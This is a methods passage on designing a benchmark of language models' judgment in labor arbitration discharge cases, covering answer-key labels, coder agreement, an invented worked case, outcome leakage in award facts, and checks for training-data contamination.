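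Unusual remedies also need a rule. In their earlier paper on the same discharges, Cooper and colleagues reported nine awards that gave the grievant a right to the next vacancy instead of immediate reinstatement. That paper counted 240 reinstatements without back pay, and the later one counts 249, so the researchers appear to have moved the nine into that category. That is reasonable, but a model that answered "next vacancy" would be right under one version of the answer key and have no matching option under the other.

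A more serious flaw in the scale is that code 2 amounts to an unpaid suspension lasting until the award. In the Minnesota discharge cases, the award came an average of 275 days after the alleged offense. Cooper and colleagues found that grievants who returned without back pay had lost an average of 8.67 months' pay. When employers chose to suspend someone, the typical suspension was about a week.

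Delay can therefore change the code even when the arbitrator's view of the right penalty stays the same. A three-month suspension is code 2 if the award comes three months after the discharge, but code 3 if it comes after a year and the arbitrator orders back pay for the other nine months. A model could agree that three months is the right suspension and still choose the wrong code.

Code 2 also does not always mean a heavier penalty than code 3. An employee reinstated after three months without back pay loses less pay than one reinstated after a year with six months' pay. In Minnesota, code 2 was harsher on average. When arbitrators reduced a discharge to a suspension with partial back pay, the suspension averaged about 56 working days, excluding one extreme case. That is less than a third of the average loss under code 2. Bognanno and colleagues ordered the outcomes from the employer's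 best result to its worst, which suits a study of who wins, but a test of proportionality needs the length of the penalty.

The answer key should therefore have two entries, one for the penalty the arbitrator thought the offense deserved and one for the remedy the arbitrator ordered, including how many months of pay the employee lost. Many awards won't state the deserved penalty. For those, coders should write "not stated" rather than infer the penalty from the remedy.

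### Why guilt, procedure and penalty need separate labels

The same outcome can also follow from different findings. A grievant may return with full back pay because someone else committed the offense, because the employer never investigated, or because the arbitrator found discharge too severe and the contract then allowed only full back pay. If the answer key records only "full back pay," a model that reaches this result by accepting a guilty employee's denial is scored as fully correct.

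*A study of reversal determinants in discipline and discharge arbitration awards* sorted the reasons arbitrators gave for overturning discipline in a sample of 269 private-sector cases and found five main ones: weak evidence, mitigating circumstances, arbitrary or unequal treatment, poor administration of the rules, and procedural errors that harmed the grievant's rights. A single outcome label would not show whether a model recognizes some of these reasons better than others.

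Nels Nelson, an arbitrator and professor of labor relations, made a related point in comments published with the study by Cooper and colleagues. He divided a discharge decision into three stages: whether the grievant did anything wrong, whether a guilty grievant gets the job back, and whether back pay comes with it. He compared members of the National Academy of Arbitrators with non-members at each stage. Members found misconduct somewhat more often, in 83 percent of cases against 77 percent. Both groups reinstated guilty grievants at the same rate, about a third of the time. The largest difference was in back pay, which members denied to 72 percent of the guilty grievants they reinstated and non-members to 49 percent. Most of this detail would not appear in a comparison of how often each group upheld discharges.

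Nelson had to infer the stages from the outcomes, however, and treated every complete union victory as a finding of no misconduct. This may explain why, to his surprise, arbitrators seemed to find misconduct more often when the grievant was on a last-chance agreement (89 percent against 78 percent), although an old offense shouldn't affect whether someone committed a new one. Some grievants without such agreements whom he counted as innocent may have been guilty but won on procedure or on the severity of the penalty, which are harder to argue under a last-chance agreement. Separate labels for each stage could settle this question, which the outcome data can't.

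Procedure needs two labels, one for whether the arbitrator found a flaw and one for whether the flaw changed the result. Bognanno and colleagues imagine an employee who did fight at work and an investigator who was biased against him. Some arbitrators would overturn the discharge because of the bias, while others would decide that the proven fight mattered more. Both groups would record the same flaw. A model that overlooked the bias has made a different error from one that noticed it but gave it less weight than the arbitrator did.

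### The Seven Tests and the standard of proof

Most arbitrators don't treat Daugherty's Seven Tests as the definition of just cause, so the tests are a poor choice for labels or for defining the term to the model. Bognanno and colleagues found that 135 of the 1,432 discharge awards, or 9.4 percent, followed the list. Arbitrators upheld the discharge in 57 percent of those 135, slightly more than in the whole sample, although a single "no" answer is normally supposed to defeat the employer. In the larger sample of all discipline awards, Cooper and colleagues found 80 in which at least one side had invoked the tests, and the arbitrator used them in only 28 of those. According to the 2024 conference slides *Just Cause*, most arbitrators no longer apply the tests as a formula or require the employer to pass all seven.

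Dilts and Moore (2009), in *Do Arbitrators Use Just Cause Standards in Deciding Discharge and Discipline Cases?*, seem to have found the opposite. They used rule induction, a machine-learning method that searches for if-then rules linking a case's features to its outcome. According to Bognanno and colleagues, they analyzed 256 awards that BNA published in 2003 and 2004. Rules built from Daugherty's tests classified nearly 90 percent of the outcomes correctly, and Dilts and Moore concluded that arbitrators share a common law of just cause.

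The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Bognanno and colleagues counted the arbitrators who used Daugherty's list as a checklist, while Dilts and Moore examined whether the factors on it correlated with outcomes. Arbitrators can consider notice, investigation and proportionality without mentioning Daugherty, and probably most do.

The 90 percent figure is also easier to reach than it sounds, because the answers to these questions come from an arbitrator who has already decided the case. An arbitrator who reduces a discharge will normally explain that the penalty was too severe, which answers the seventh question "no" and nearly states the outcome. The accuracy of rules that start from such answers is evidence that awards are internally consistent, but not that anyone could have predicted the result from the raw facts, which is what a model has to do.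 The arbitrator's answers to the seven questions should therefore be in the key and left out of the case given to the model.

The standard of proof raises a similar problem. Arbitrators named no standard in 76 percent of the discharge awards, preponderance of the evidence in 10 percent, clear and convincing evidence in 12 percent, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt in 2 percent. Bognanno and colleagues estimate that either of the two stricter standards lowered the chance of an upheld discharge by about 20 percentage points, after controlling for the type of offense, the individual arbitrator and other differences.

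That is a large effect, but the standard may not account for all of it. Arbitrators who already doubt the employer's evidence have a reason to mention a demanding standard, while those who find the evidence overwhelming don't need to mention any standard. The standard named in an award may therefore partly reveal the result.

It isn't obvious what to tell the model when an arbitrator names no standard of proof. Bognanno and colleagues argue that these arbitrators usually applied preponderance, because outcomes in their awards did not differ significantly from those in awards that named it. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. Their estimate still had arbitrators upholding discharges about 10 percentage points less often when they named preponderance than when they named nothing, and with only 142 such awards the study could easily have missed a real difference. St. Antoine,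 responding to Cooper and colleagues, doubted the assumption for another reason. The long-running arbitration board for U.S. Steel and its union deliberately never named a standard and wrote only that the evidence had "convinced" or "persuaded" it, so nobody can tell from its wording whether it required more proof for theft than for absenteeism.

When an award doesn't state the standard of proof, it makes sense to record "not stated" in the key, give the model preponderance of the evidence as a default, and rerun a sample of cases under the clear and convincing standard. If few answers change, the choice of standard hardly matters. It should matter least where the employee admits the act, since the standard mainly affects the finding of guilt, not the penalty. Cooper and colleagues' figures fit that explanation. In the 39 awards that required proof beyond a reasonable doubt, arbitrators upheld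 the discipline in 16, canceled it entirely in 16, and reduced it in only seven.

### Labeling by language model

A language model can do much of the slow work of reading hundreds of awards and assigning a dozen labels to each. The CLC-UKET dataset is the closest existing example. Xie and colleagues started with 52,339 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal and removed the one-page decisions, many of which only record a withdrawn claim or an employer that never responded, leaving 19,090. They then had GPT-4, a model from 2023, read each decision and extract the facts, the claims, the laws and precedents cited, the reasons, the detailed orders and the general outcome. The outcome also received one of four labels: the claimant wins, partly wins, loses, or "other."

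For the prediction test, the researchers dropped cases in which GPT-4 had found no substantial facts or claims, which left 14,582. They used most of these to train smaller models, with GPT-4's labels. For the 1,371 cases used for scoring, a doctoral student in law read the full judgments and labeled the outcomes by hand. This is a good way to divide the work, because labeling errors do the most damage in the cases used for scoring.

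The fact summaries for those 1,371 cases still came from GPT-4 and averaged only 88 words. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries may omit details that decided the case, such as a late filing. Such omissions would be worse in a test of proportionality, because the summary may well leave out an old warning or a co-worker's lighter penalty, and the model would then be judging a different case from the one the arbitrator decided.

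The same group had already checked GPT-4's work on a smaller sample. In *Automatic Information Extraction From Employment Tribunal Judgements Using Large Language Models*, Ribeiro de Faria, Xie and Steffek (2024) had a legal expert review its output for 260 decisions. The expert found the facts accurate in 94.2 percent of the decisions and the four-way outcome label accurate in 91.2 percent. The sample matched the mix of lengths in the whole collection, so 163 of the decisions were one page long. Among the 124 decisions with enough information for a prediction test, the facts were accurate in 91.9 percent and the label in 95.2 percent.

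The kinds of error are more instructive than the rates. GPT-4 got about 23 outcome labels wrong. In 16 of those cases, it labeled a withdrawn claim "other," although it labeled most withdrawals as losses for the claimant. When a claimant won but received less money for being partly to blame, GPT-4 sometimes labeled the result a win and sometimes a partial win. The reviewers thought either label was defensible and objected only to the inconsistency. Current models would probably make fewer plain mistakes than GPT-4, but no model can apply a rule consistently if nobody has written it down. Arbitration awards have many similar borderline cases, like an award that reinstates an employee only if they first pass a drug test.

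### Checking the labels by double coding

In double coding, two people label the same awards and then compare results. Neither sees the other's labels or the model's until both have finished. Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues instead showed GPT-4's output to an expert and asked whether it was right, but a reader who has just seen a plausible label is more likely to accept it.

Raw agreement between coders can be misleading when one label is very common, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa as well. It measures how far the coders exceeded the agreement that chance alone would produce:

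kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders who assigned the four outcomes at random in the Minnesota proportions would agree on about 35 percent of awards. If real coders agreed on 90 percent, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35), or about 0.85. A much lower kappa for the outcome label would suggest that the coding rules are unclear, since awards normally state the remedy.

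Xie and colleagues report a kappa of 0.42 between two legal experts who predicted outcomes from short summaries of the facts and claims. That figure reflects how hard the cases were to predict, not how reliably people can read an outcome from a finished judgment.

Coders will disagree more about the labels for guilt, procedure and penalty than about the outcome. Nelson warned that the law students who coded the Minnesota awards had to do a good deal of "reading between the lines" and sometimes assume what an arbitrator had in mind. Cooper and colleagues gave no figure for how often their coders agreed.

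A practical procedure would begin with both coders labeling perhaps 30 awards in full, discussing every difference and writing a rule for it. They then label a fresh sample of about 200, chosen to include enough of the rarer outcomes, and a third person with arbitration experience settles the remaining disagreements. The researcher compares the model's labels with the settled ones, label by label. If the model labels remedies reliably but poorly judges whether a procedural flaw changed the result, it can label the remedies for the whole collection while people label the rest. Where even the experienced reader can't tell what the arbitrator meant, the label should be "unclear," and the case should not count toward the score on that point.

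### A worked case

The following case is invented, as is the award behind it. The model would read this text:

> The grievant has run a packaging machine for 14 years. His only earlier discipline is a written warning for lateness six years ago. Company rules require operators to put a personal lock on the power switch before they reach into a machine, so that nobody can start it. The company trained him in this rule. On March 3 he cleared a jam without his lock. A supervisor saw him and reported it. Nobody was hurt. The plant manager discharged him the next morning without interviewing him. Eleven months earlier, the same manager had suspended another operator for three days for the same act. That operator had nine years' service and no earlier discipline. The contract reads: "The Company shall not discipline or discharge any employee except for just cause." It does not limit the remedy.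 The company argues that a missing lock can kill someone, that the grievant knew the rule, and that an interview would have changed nothing because he admits what he did. The union argues that the company never heard his side, punished a co-worker far less, and ignored 14 years of good service. The grievant has been off the payroll for nine months.

The instructions and questions come next:

> Decide as a reasonable arbitrator would. The company must prove just cause by a preponderance of the evidence. Do not defer to its choice of penalty. Did the grievant break the rule? Was the company's procedure fair, and if not, should that change the result? Did the company have just cause to discharge him? If not, did it have just cause for lesser discipline, what penalty would have been just, and how much back pay should he receive?

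In the invented award, the arbitrator finds that the grievant broke the rule. She criticizes the company for not interviewing him but concludes that the lack of an interview did him no harm, since he admits the act. She finds discharge too severe because of his long service and the co-worker's three-day suspension, writes that "a suspension was in order," and reinstates him without back pay. The answer key for this award follows.

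| Label | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guilt | Proved, by admission |
| Procedural flaw | Yes, no interview |
| Did the flaw change the result? | No |
| Just cause for discharge | No |
| Just cause for lesser discipline | Yes |
| Reasons for the reduction | Length of service, unequal treatment |
| Penalty deserved | Suspension, length not stated |
| Remedy ordered | Reinstatement without back pay |
| Pay lost | Nine months |
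| Standard of proof | Not stated |
| Seven Tests | Not used |

Two careful coders might still disagree about the third entry, because an arbitrator who criticizes the company may have let that criticism influence the remedy. A written rule would settle the question, such as counting a flaw as changing the result only if the arbitrator gives it as a reason.

Other arbitrators could reasonably have decided the case differently. One who was strict about procedure might have canceled the discipline altogether because of the missing interview. A deferential one still might not have upheld the discharge, because even Whitley McCoy's deferential standard required a penalty consistent with those in similar cases.

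Suppose a model answers that the grievant broke the rule, that the missing interview did no harm, and that a three-day suspension would have been just, with back pay for the rest of the nine months. On the four-outcome scale this answer is code 3 and the award is code 2, so the model is scored as wrong. Yet its answer matches the arbitrator's findings on guilt, procedure and the excessive penalty. Its remedy arguably follows from her reasoning better than her own does, since she objected to unequal treatment but left the grievant without nine months' pay for conduct that got a co-worker a three-day suspension.

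Another model's answer is that the conduct fully deserved discharge, that the co-worker's suspension is irrelevant, and that the grievant should be reinstated without back pay only because nobody interviewed him. This answer is correct on the four-outcome scale, even though it differs from the arbitrator's judgment of what the offense deserved, which the test is meant to measure.

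## Keeping the arbitrator's conclusion out of the facts

Most awards have a section that sets out the facts, which the arbitrator usually writes already knowing who will win. In *The Art of Opinion Writing* (1982), the management lawyer Stuart Bernstein warned a meeting of arbitrators about "the temptation to write the facts to support the conclusion." A model given this section can infer the outcome from how the facts are presented, a form of outcome leakage, and match the award without judging the case.

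### How the result gets into the facts

Bernstein had himself been tempted to fit the facts to a conclusion. He once served as the neutral arbitrator in a case about an employee suspended for two days for walking off the job. Few parties would appoint him because he was known as a management advocate, so he wanted to rule for the union to prove his impartiality. He tried three approaches to the facts but could not write a satisfactory opinion for the union, so he upheld the suspension.

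Bernstein heard from a colleague about a company that had fired an employee for doing manual labor for someone else while on sick leave. The other employer's supervisor testified that the employee had done the work. The arbitrator ruled for the employee in an opinion that described the company's case as surmise and suspicion and omitted the supervisor's testimony. Bernstein remarks that the opinion "reads well." A model given only the facts in the opinion would probably rule for the employee too, and the researcher would score that ruling as correct.

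Arbitrators can also omit material for innocent reasons. In Garrett, Aaron and colleagues' panel discussion *Problems in Opinion-Writing* (1965), Thomas Kennedy told fellow arbitrators that he had stopped including separate sections for each side's arguments because they made his opinions too long. Herbert Sherman merged the two sides' arguments and concentrated on the major ones. Benjamin Aaron thought it best not to mention an argument without merit. These habits make awards easier to read, but they tend to remove the losing side's weaker points, even though the arbitrator heard them.

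Some arbitrators guard against this. Bernstein describes how David Wolff, before considering the decision, brought a draft of the facts to the members of an airline pilots' grievance board and asked whether it was fair. Facts prepared that way would be excellent material for a test, but Bernstein says a reader of a published award can't tell whether its account of the facts is fair.

### What counts as leakage

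Explicit leakage states the result or something that could only follow from it. "The grievance is sustained" is an obvious example, but the phrase "before his reinstatement" in a sentence about dates reveals just as much. Implicit leakage shows what the arbitrator thought of the evidence or the parties' conduct. For example, writing that the employer "failed to interview" two witnesses, rather than the neutral "did not interview", suggests that it should have interviewed them and helps a reader guess who won.

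A finding of guilt doesn't count as leakage in a test of proportionality, because the model needs it to judge whether the penalty fits the offense. If the arbitrator believed a witness who saw the grievant throw a wrench, telling the model so makes an upheld discharge more likely, but the model still has to decide whether discharge was too severe.

If the arbitrator found that the worker never threw the wrench, there was nothing to punish, so telling the model about that finding gives it the answer. Such cases belong in a separate test, where the model judges guilt without seeing the finding.

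A researcher can check other sentences by asking whether a neutral clerk who sat through the hearing could have written them before the arbitrator decided. Any sentence the clerk couldn't have written needs rewriting.

### The employment tribunal experiment

In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured how much leakage matters in British employment cases. They divided 13,253 Employment Tribunal judgments into 33,158 claims, since one judgment may decide several, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. Their models predicted whether the claimant won, lost or got some other result, such as an order for more evidence. For each claim, the models received a few words describing it and a short summary of the facts from the CLC-UKET dataset. GPT-4 had written those summaries under instructions to leave out the outcome.

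A language model labeled 32,030 of the claims for training. For the remaining 1,128, which formed the test set, a human expert read the full judgments and recorded the outcomes. Two doctoral students specializing in employment law then predicted these outcomes from the same short texts that the models received, and marked any text that revealed the outcome. At least one of them marked the texts for 289 claims, or 25.6 percent, even though GPT-4 had been told to omit the outcome.

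The researchers scored predictions by macro-F1. For each outcome, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that were right, and recall is the share of the claims with that outcome that the model found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for winning, losing and "other," so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. Here it runs from 0 to 100.

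The best model was a simple classifier that learned how strongly each three-word phrase pointed to each outcome. The researchers used DeepSeek, a language model, to identify which of the classifier's 5,000 phrases plausibly disclosed the result. It flagged 200, including "respondents failed to" and "claimant failed to." They then tested the classifier with and without those phrases.

| Who or what made the prediction | Macro-F1 |
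|---|---|
| Best model, all phrases | 62.3 |
| Same model, with the 200 phrases removed from the test texts | 60.9 |
| Same type of model, retrained without the 200 phrases | 61.6 |
| A model using only the 200 phrases | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek, shown five solved examples | 54 |
| Doctoral students, same texts | about 51 |
| DeepSeek, shown no examples | 47 |

All but one of the trained classifiers also did better on the claims the students had marked as leaking than on the rest. The exception used only single words, so it couldn't recognize a phrase such as "was unfairly dismissed."

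A classifier using only 200 phrases, 4 percent of the total, beat two students with legal training. The students had read the same texts, including the giveaways, and still did worse, so the result doesn't show that the phrases simply announced who won. Unlike the students, the classifier had the advantage of learning from more than 32,000 labeled claims which phrases usually go with which outcomes. Some of the flagged phrases may not be leaks. For example, "unauthorised deduction from" strongly predicted a win, but it looks like part of the name of a claim for unpaid wages. If claimants win such claims more often than others, the phrase is a legitimate clue that was available before the hearing.

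Removing the phrases and retraining lowered the score by less than one point. Watson and colleagues take this as encouraging evidence that models can find useful information in judgments after the obvious cues are gone. They may be right, but the drop would also be small if plenty of leakage remained in phrases that DeepSeek had not flagged, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

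There is good reason to doubt that the list of 200 was accurate. A law professor and a doctoral candidate independently checked a sample of 30 phrases and agreed with each other on 73 percent of them. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67 percent and with the professor on 53 percent. The sample was designed to include 20 phrases that DeepSeek had flagged as leaks, so a reviewer who called all 30 leaks would also have agreed with it 67 percent of the time.

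The 25.6 percent figure is also uncertain. It includes claims that only one of the two students thought leaked the outcome, which pushes it up. But their written instructions were to check whether the text explicitly revealed the outcome, so they may have missed subtler hints.

### What deleting phrases can't fix

A list of phrases would not have helped with the sick-leave award, because the problem there was a missing witness. *Discovering Significant Topics from Legal Decisions with Selective Inference* (2024) raises the same concern about court decisions, because a judge may have arranged the facts to favor the outcome, and deleting every passage that mentions the outcome would not undo that.

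In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in US court cases by predicting outcomes from the framing of the facts alone. They report AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss, so 0.5 is guessing. When the facts came from judges' findings after a trial, predictions from framing alone had an AUC of 0.72 in one group of cases and 0.66 in another. When the facts came from plaintiffs' complaints, the AUC was only 0.57 and 0.54. Cases that go to trial differ from those at the complaint stage in other ways, so who wrote the facts may not explain the whole gap. Still, an arbitration award is much more like a judge's findings than like a complaint.

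### Documents written before the decision

The surest remedy is to use documents written before the decision, since nobody could have slanted them to fit it. Few researchers have done so. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) cites a review of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 actually did, and most of the others worked from the text of the judgment itself.

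The European Court of Human Rights often publishes a summary of an applicant's complaint years before it rules. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021) trained the same models on the same cases, once with these early summaries and once with the facts section of the final judgment. For judgments from 2019, one model scored a macro-F1 of 92 with the final facts and 64 with the early summaries. For 2018 the scores were 83 and 67, and the results for 2016 and 2017 were similar. In 2020 the model scored higher with the summaries (60) than with the final facts (56), and the researchers could not explain why.

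The final facts were slightly longer than the early summaries, but shortening them to match made little difference. Medvedeva and colleagues conclude that the ruling affects how the court words the facts. That is plausible, but the final facts also contain evidence missing from the early summaries, which give only the applicant's side. The final facts add the government's reply and whatever the court learned by investigating, so some of the 28-point gap for 2019 comes from evidence that a fair test would include.

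A large test can be built from documents that predate the outcome. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, used 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 US civil cases. They dropped the document that recorded each case's outcome and everything filed on or after that document's date. Their forecasts of whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle were correct 61 percent of the time. Plaintiff losses, the most common outcome, made up 44 percent of the cases. Their system used 98 extracted features, and a current language model reading the whole file might do better. Even so, a researcher who sees 90 percent agreement on a test built from awards should check whether the arbitrator's conclusion leaked into the texts before attributing the result to the model's judgment.

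In arbitration, the equivalent documents are the grievance form, the employer's discharge letter, any stipulation (facts that both sides accept), the hearing transcript and the briefs (each side's written arguments). A stipulation is the best of these for testing proportionality, since it removes the dispute about what happened. Briefs are slanted on purpose, since Bernstein considers it the advocate's job to highlight favorable facts and play down the others, so a test case should use both sides' briefs or neither. *ClassActionPrediction* (2022) relied on plaintiffs' complaints in US class actions, which avoids the court's hindsight but leaves out the defendant's answer.

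These documents are harder to get than awards, and a researcher would normally have to ask the union or the employer for them. Even 50 cases would be worth requesting, because a small set can show how much relying on awards distorts the results for the other cases. The researcher would write two versions of each case, one from the briefs and one from the award, and give both to the model. If the model agrees with the arbitrator much more often on the award versions, the arbitrators' selection of facts probably accounts for part of the score, although their findings on disputed evidence could too.

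### Rewriting the facts as contentions

For most cases only the award will exist, so the practical course is to rewrite its disputed facts as what each side contends and leave the undisputed ones as plain statements. "The company says" and "the union says" use the same neutral verb for both sides, whereas "the company claims" and "the union explains" would hint that the union won.

Whoever rewrites the facts should not know the result. One person can cut the arbitrator's discussion and decision from the award and pass only the remainder to a second person or a language model. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) offers a usable prompt layout. One prompt extracts a party's claims from a court record, keeping as close to the original wording as possible. The claims then go beside a list of the evidence that shows who submitted each item. The study next had a model infer what facts the court would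 find, but a just cause test should stop before that step.

The following sentences are invented, but awards contain many like them.

| Sentence in the award | Problem | Sentence in the test case |
|---|---|---|
| "At the time of his reinstatement, the grievant had been off work for seven months." | Explicit leakage | The grievant has been off the payroll for seven months. |
| "The company could offer nothing but a supervisor's vague recollection that it had announced the rule." | Implicit leakage | The company says it announced the rule, and a supervisor testified that he remembers this. The union says nobody told the grievant. Neither side offered a written record. |
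| "I credit the foreman's testimony that the grievant threw the wrench." | None for a question about the penalty, which needs this finding | Take it as proved that the grievant threw the wrench. |

The union's position in the second row would have to come from elsewhere in the award. If the arbitrator never mentions it, the rewriter must leave it out, however likely it seems. The rewriting can also remove accurate information, since the supervisor may really have been vague and the arbitrator was there to hear him. If the award quotes what he said, the quotation should go into the test case so that the model can judge whether he was vague.

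Language models can also leak the outcome when they rewrite a case. Spangher and colleagues checked 20 fact summaries from one group of cases by hand and found that 5 were entirely invented. The source documents were short forms that sent a case back by agreement and contained no facts, so the extracting model made up a standard story. Because such forms nearly always went with the same outcome, the invented story became a clue to it. The researchers removed 2,639 cases that came from very short documents or consent forms, about 5 percent of that group, and 94 percent of the removed cases had the same outcome. A researcher working with awards can prevent this by skipping any that lack a real account of the facts and by requiring a source passage for every sentence in the test case.

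### Auditing the test cases

Even careful rewriting will miss some leaks, so people who have never seen the awards should read the finished cases and guess the outcomes. Two readers with arbitration experience would be a reasonable minimum. The instructions Watson and colleagues gave their students are a good starting point: work separately, don't look up the case, and record which part of the text revealed the result. Readers should also quote the exact words and mark hints as well as plain statements.

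A correct guess doesn't prove leakage, because an experienced reader ought to be right fairly often on the merits and might also remember the award, as a model might from its training. The reader's reason for the guess helps show whether there is a leak. Citing 14 years of good service is a proper use of the facts, but if the reader cites the phrase "a mere oversight", the wording has leaked the arbitrator's conclusion, and the sentence needs to be rewritten again and checked by a new reader.

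Software can find patterns that people miss. Spangher and colleagues had a separate language model try to name the winner from the facts alone, and they revised their extraction until the model found no genuine leaks. A simple count of which words went with which outcomes then turned up more, including stock language about settlements, that had looked harmless in individual cases. The word count needs at least a few hundred awards, because in a small set some words will go with one outcome by chance.

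Cases that still leak the arbitrator's conclusion after these steps should stay in the data with a label, and the researcher should report their scores separately. Suppose a test has 300 cases, 75 of them leaking, and the model agrees with the arbitrator in 80 percent of the leaking cases and 60 percent of the clean ones. The overall agreement rate is 65 percent, but 60 percent is the better estimate of what the model can do without hints.

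Leakage would not explain the whole 20-point difference, however. Arbitrators may write most bluntly when a case is one-sided, so the leaking cases could also be the easy ones. To separate the two explanations, the researcher can run the model on the original and rewritten versions of the same cases. If agreement falls from 80 to 62 percent after a rewrite that kept every relevant fact, most of the advantage came from the wording. If it stays near 80, the cases were probably easier to decide.

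## Checking whether the model has already seen the award

If an award, or a summary of it, was in a model's training data, the model can give the arbitrator's result from memory. This problem, called contamination, makes even a carefully written test case useless. Rewriting the facts won't fix it, because the model learned the result before it was given the case.

### Doctrine and memory

A model can learn doctrine from past awards without spoiling the test, because knowing doctrine is part of the skill being tested. Arbitrators also learn doctrine from earlier awards and treatises, such as how their colleagues usually treat progressive discipline and last-chance agreements.

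Memory of a single result is different because it helps with only one case. A model may have memorized that the arbitrator upheld the discharge over the 58-cent can of orange juice, but that doesn't show how it would judge a new theft case, which is what anybody thinking of using it needs to know.

A model's knowledge of one arbitrator's habits falls somewhere between memory of a particular award and general judgment about workplace discipline, since it carries over to that arbitrator's new cases. Leaving the arbitrator's name out of the test case mostly prevents the model from using this knowledge.

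### How an award gets into the training data

An award can enter a model's training data most directly through a public archive such as Minnesota's or Oregon's, where anyone who gathers text from the web can collect the award itself.

The model may also have seen a summary of the award, which is easier to overlook. According to Cooper and colleagues, the Minnesota bureau or its publisher has summarized each award since late 1982. Each summary has an identification number that encodes the date, the sector and which side won. A model trained on a list of those numbers could learn the result without seeing the award itself, so the test case should leave out the number too.

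If the losing side goes to court, the judge's opinion will probably recount the offense and the arbitrator's remedy. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) notes that US federal court decisions can't be copyrighted and are on several websites. The study changed the names in 500 appellate cases because models had "almost certainly seen the original opinion." Newspapers cover some disputes, especially over fired police officers. Treatises and training courses retell others for decades, including Daugherty's 1964 case about the fiber drums, which is therefore useless as a test of a current model.

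The commercial reporters keep their awards behind a paywall, which stops most automated collection, so the model has probably not seen a paywalled award. It still could have, because the paywall protects only the publisher's copy. The union may post an award it is proud of, a party may file it in court, and treatise writers draw examples from the reporters. A publisher could also license its collection to an AI developer without outsiders knowing.

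### Awards issued after the training cutoff

The strongest protection is to use only awards issued after the model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends, because that text cannot include them.

A model's training cutoff is often uncertain. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) found no stated cutoff for models from Qwen or Moonshot. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, it found that the main training data runs to September 2025 but the data for later training runs to May 2026, so the relevant cutoff is May 2026.

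Stated dates can also be wrong. *Re-Search* (2026) cites an audit that put the effective cutoff of DeepSeek-V4-Flash at July 2025, two months after the date in the company's summary of its data. An error in this direction is dangerous because the model may already have seen an award that looks new. The opposite error only excludes awards that could have been used. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated that the reliable knowledge of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ended in September 2023, most of a year before the stated cutoff. Asking the model for its cutoff doesn't help, since GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021.

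The model's release date is a safer boundary, provided the developer hasn't updated the model since. But an award issued after that date can still concern events covered in the training data. If newspapers reported an officer's firing in the spring and the arbitrator ruled in the fall, a model with a summer cutoff may have been trained on reports of the accusation and the public reaction, though not on the ruling.

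### Looking for traces of memory

For older awards, the researcher can give the model the first half of the award and ask it to continue. A model that reproduces the arbitrator's next paragraph word for word has almost certainly seen the text. The researcher has to use the award's original wording, not the rewritten test case, and should ignore passages that many awards share, such as the just cause clause.

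Failure to continue the text is much weaker evidence than success. The model may have retained the outcome but not the wording, or its training data may have included only a summary of the award. Its developer may also have trained it not to reproduce long passages. A multiple-choice version tests whether the model can recognize the original text rather than recite it. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) used one on a tax-law benchmark and put the correct option in positions the model tended not to choose, so that a preference for certain letters wouldn't be mistaken for memorization.

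Another method measures how predictable each word is to the model, on the theory that text the model has seen is more predictable. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tried this on statements and minutes of the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. The scores separated documents by period and type, not by whether the model had seen them. For one model, OLMo-2, the researchers could search the training text, and they found that the committee documents in it stopped a year before the model's stated cutoff. Awards from 1985 and 2025 also differ in style, so predictability scores would probably mislead in the same way.

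Memory of the outcome matters most, and a more direct check is to give the model only the names of the parties and the date and ask who won. A result better than guessing does not prove memory, however. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above 2 percent. A model trained only on text up to 2011 could not have memorized the answers for quarters from 2012 on, yet it had an AUC of 0.60 for them, where 0.5 is guessing. On a similar question about whether the committee had raised or lowered interest rates, a group of models that could not have memorized the answers reached 0.79, and the researchers don't know how.

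The employer's industry and the year of an arbitration case may similarly hint at the result, so it makes sense to compare a model's answers about awards issued before its training cutoff with its answers to the same question about later awards. Only a better score on the older awards is evidence of memory, and even that could reflect a change in the awards.

### Does the model depend on what it remembers?

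A model can have seen a case in training without relying on its memory of that case to answer questions about it. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (Arvin, 2025) tested for this reliance by replacing the case names and citations in a benchmark of US court opinions with fictitious ones. In the benchmark, a model reads a passage that cites an earlier case and picks that case's holding (the legal rule it established) from five options. With the fictitious names and citations, GPT-4o's macro-F1 score fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, out of a possible 1, and 88 percent of its answers stayed the same. Arvin called this encouraging but not conclusive.

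*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) repeated the test with ten models and added a version that showed only the cited case's citation. From the citation alone, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, picked the right holding 74.4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Yet replacing the names and citations with fictitious ones lowered the ten models' accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points. The models had learned much of the case law but seldom needed it for this task.

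That is reassuring for the benchmark, but it may not hold for awards. The passage around a citation often makes the holding fairly clear, whereas the facts of a discharge case can support either result. When those facts are evenly balanced, a model may be more likely to rely on memory.

Changing names takes little effort and is worth doing anyway, but someone must check the results. Demir had a language model rewrite 500 passages and had to discard 94, mostly because the model had changed too much. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cites a study that found little risk of models identifying the people in well-anonymized Swiss court decisions. But even with the names changed, a model could recognize a case from a distinctive fact, such as the 58-cent can of orange juice.

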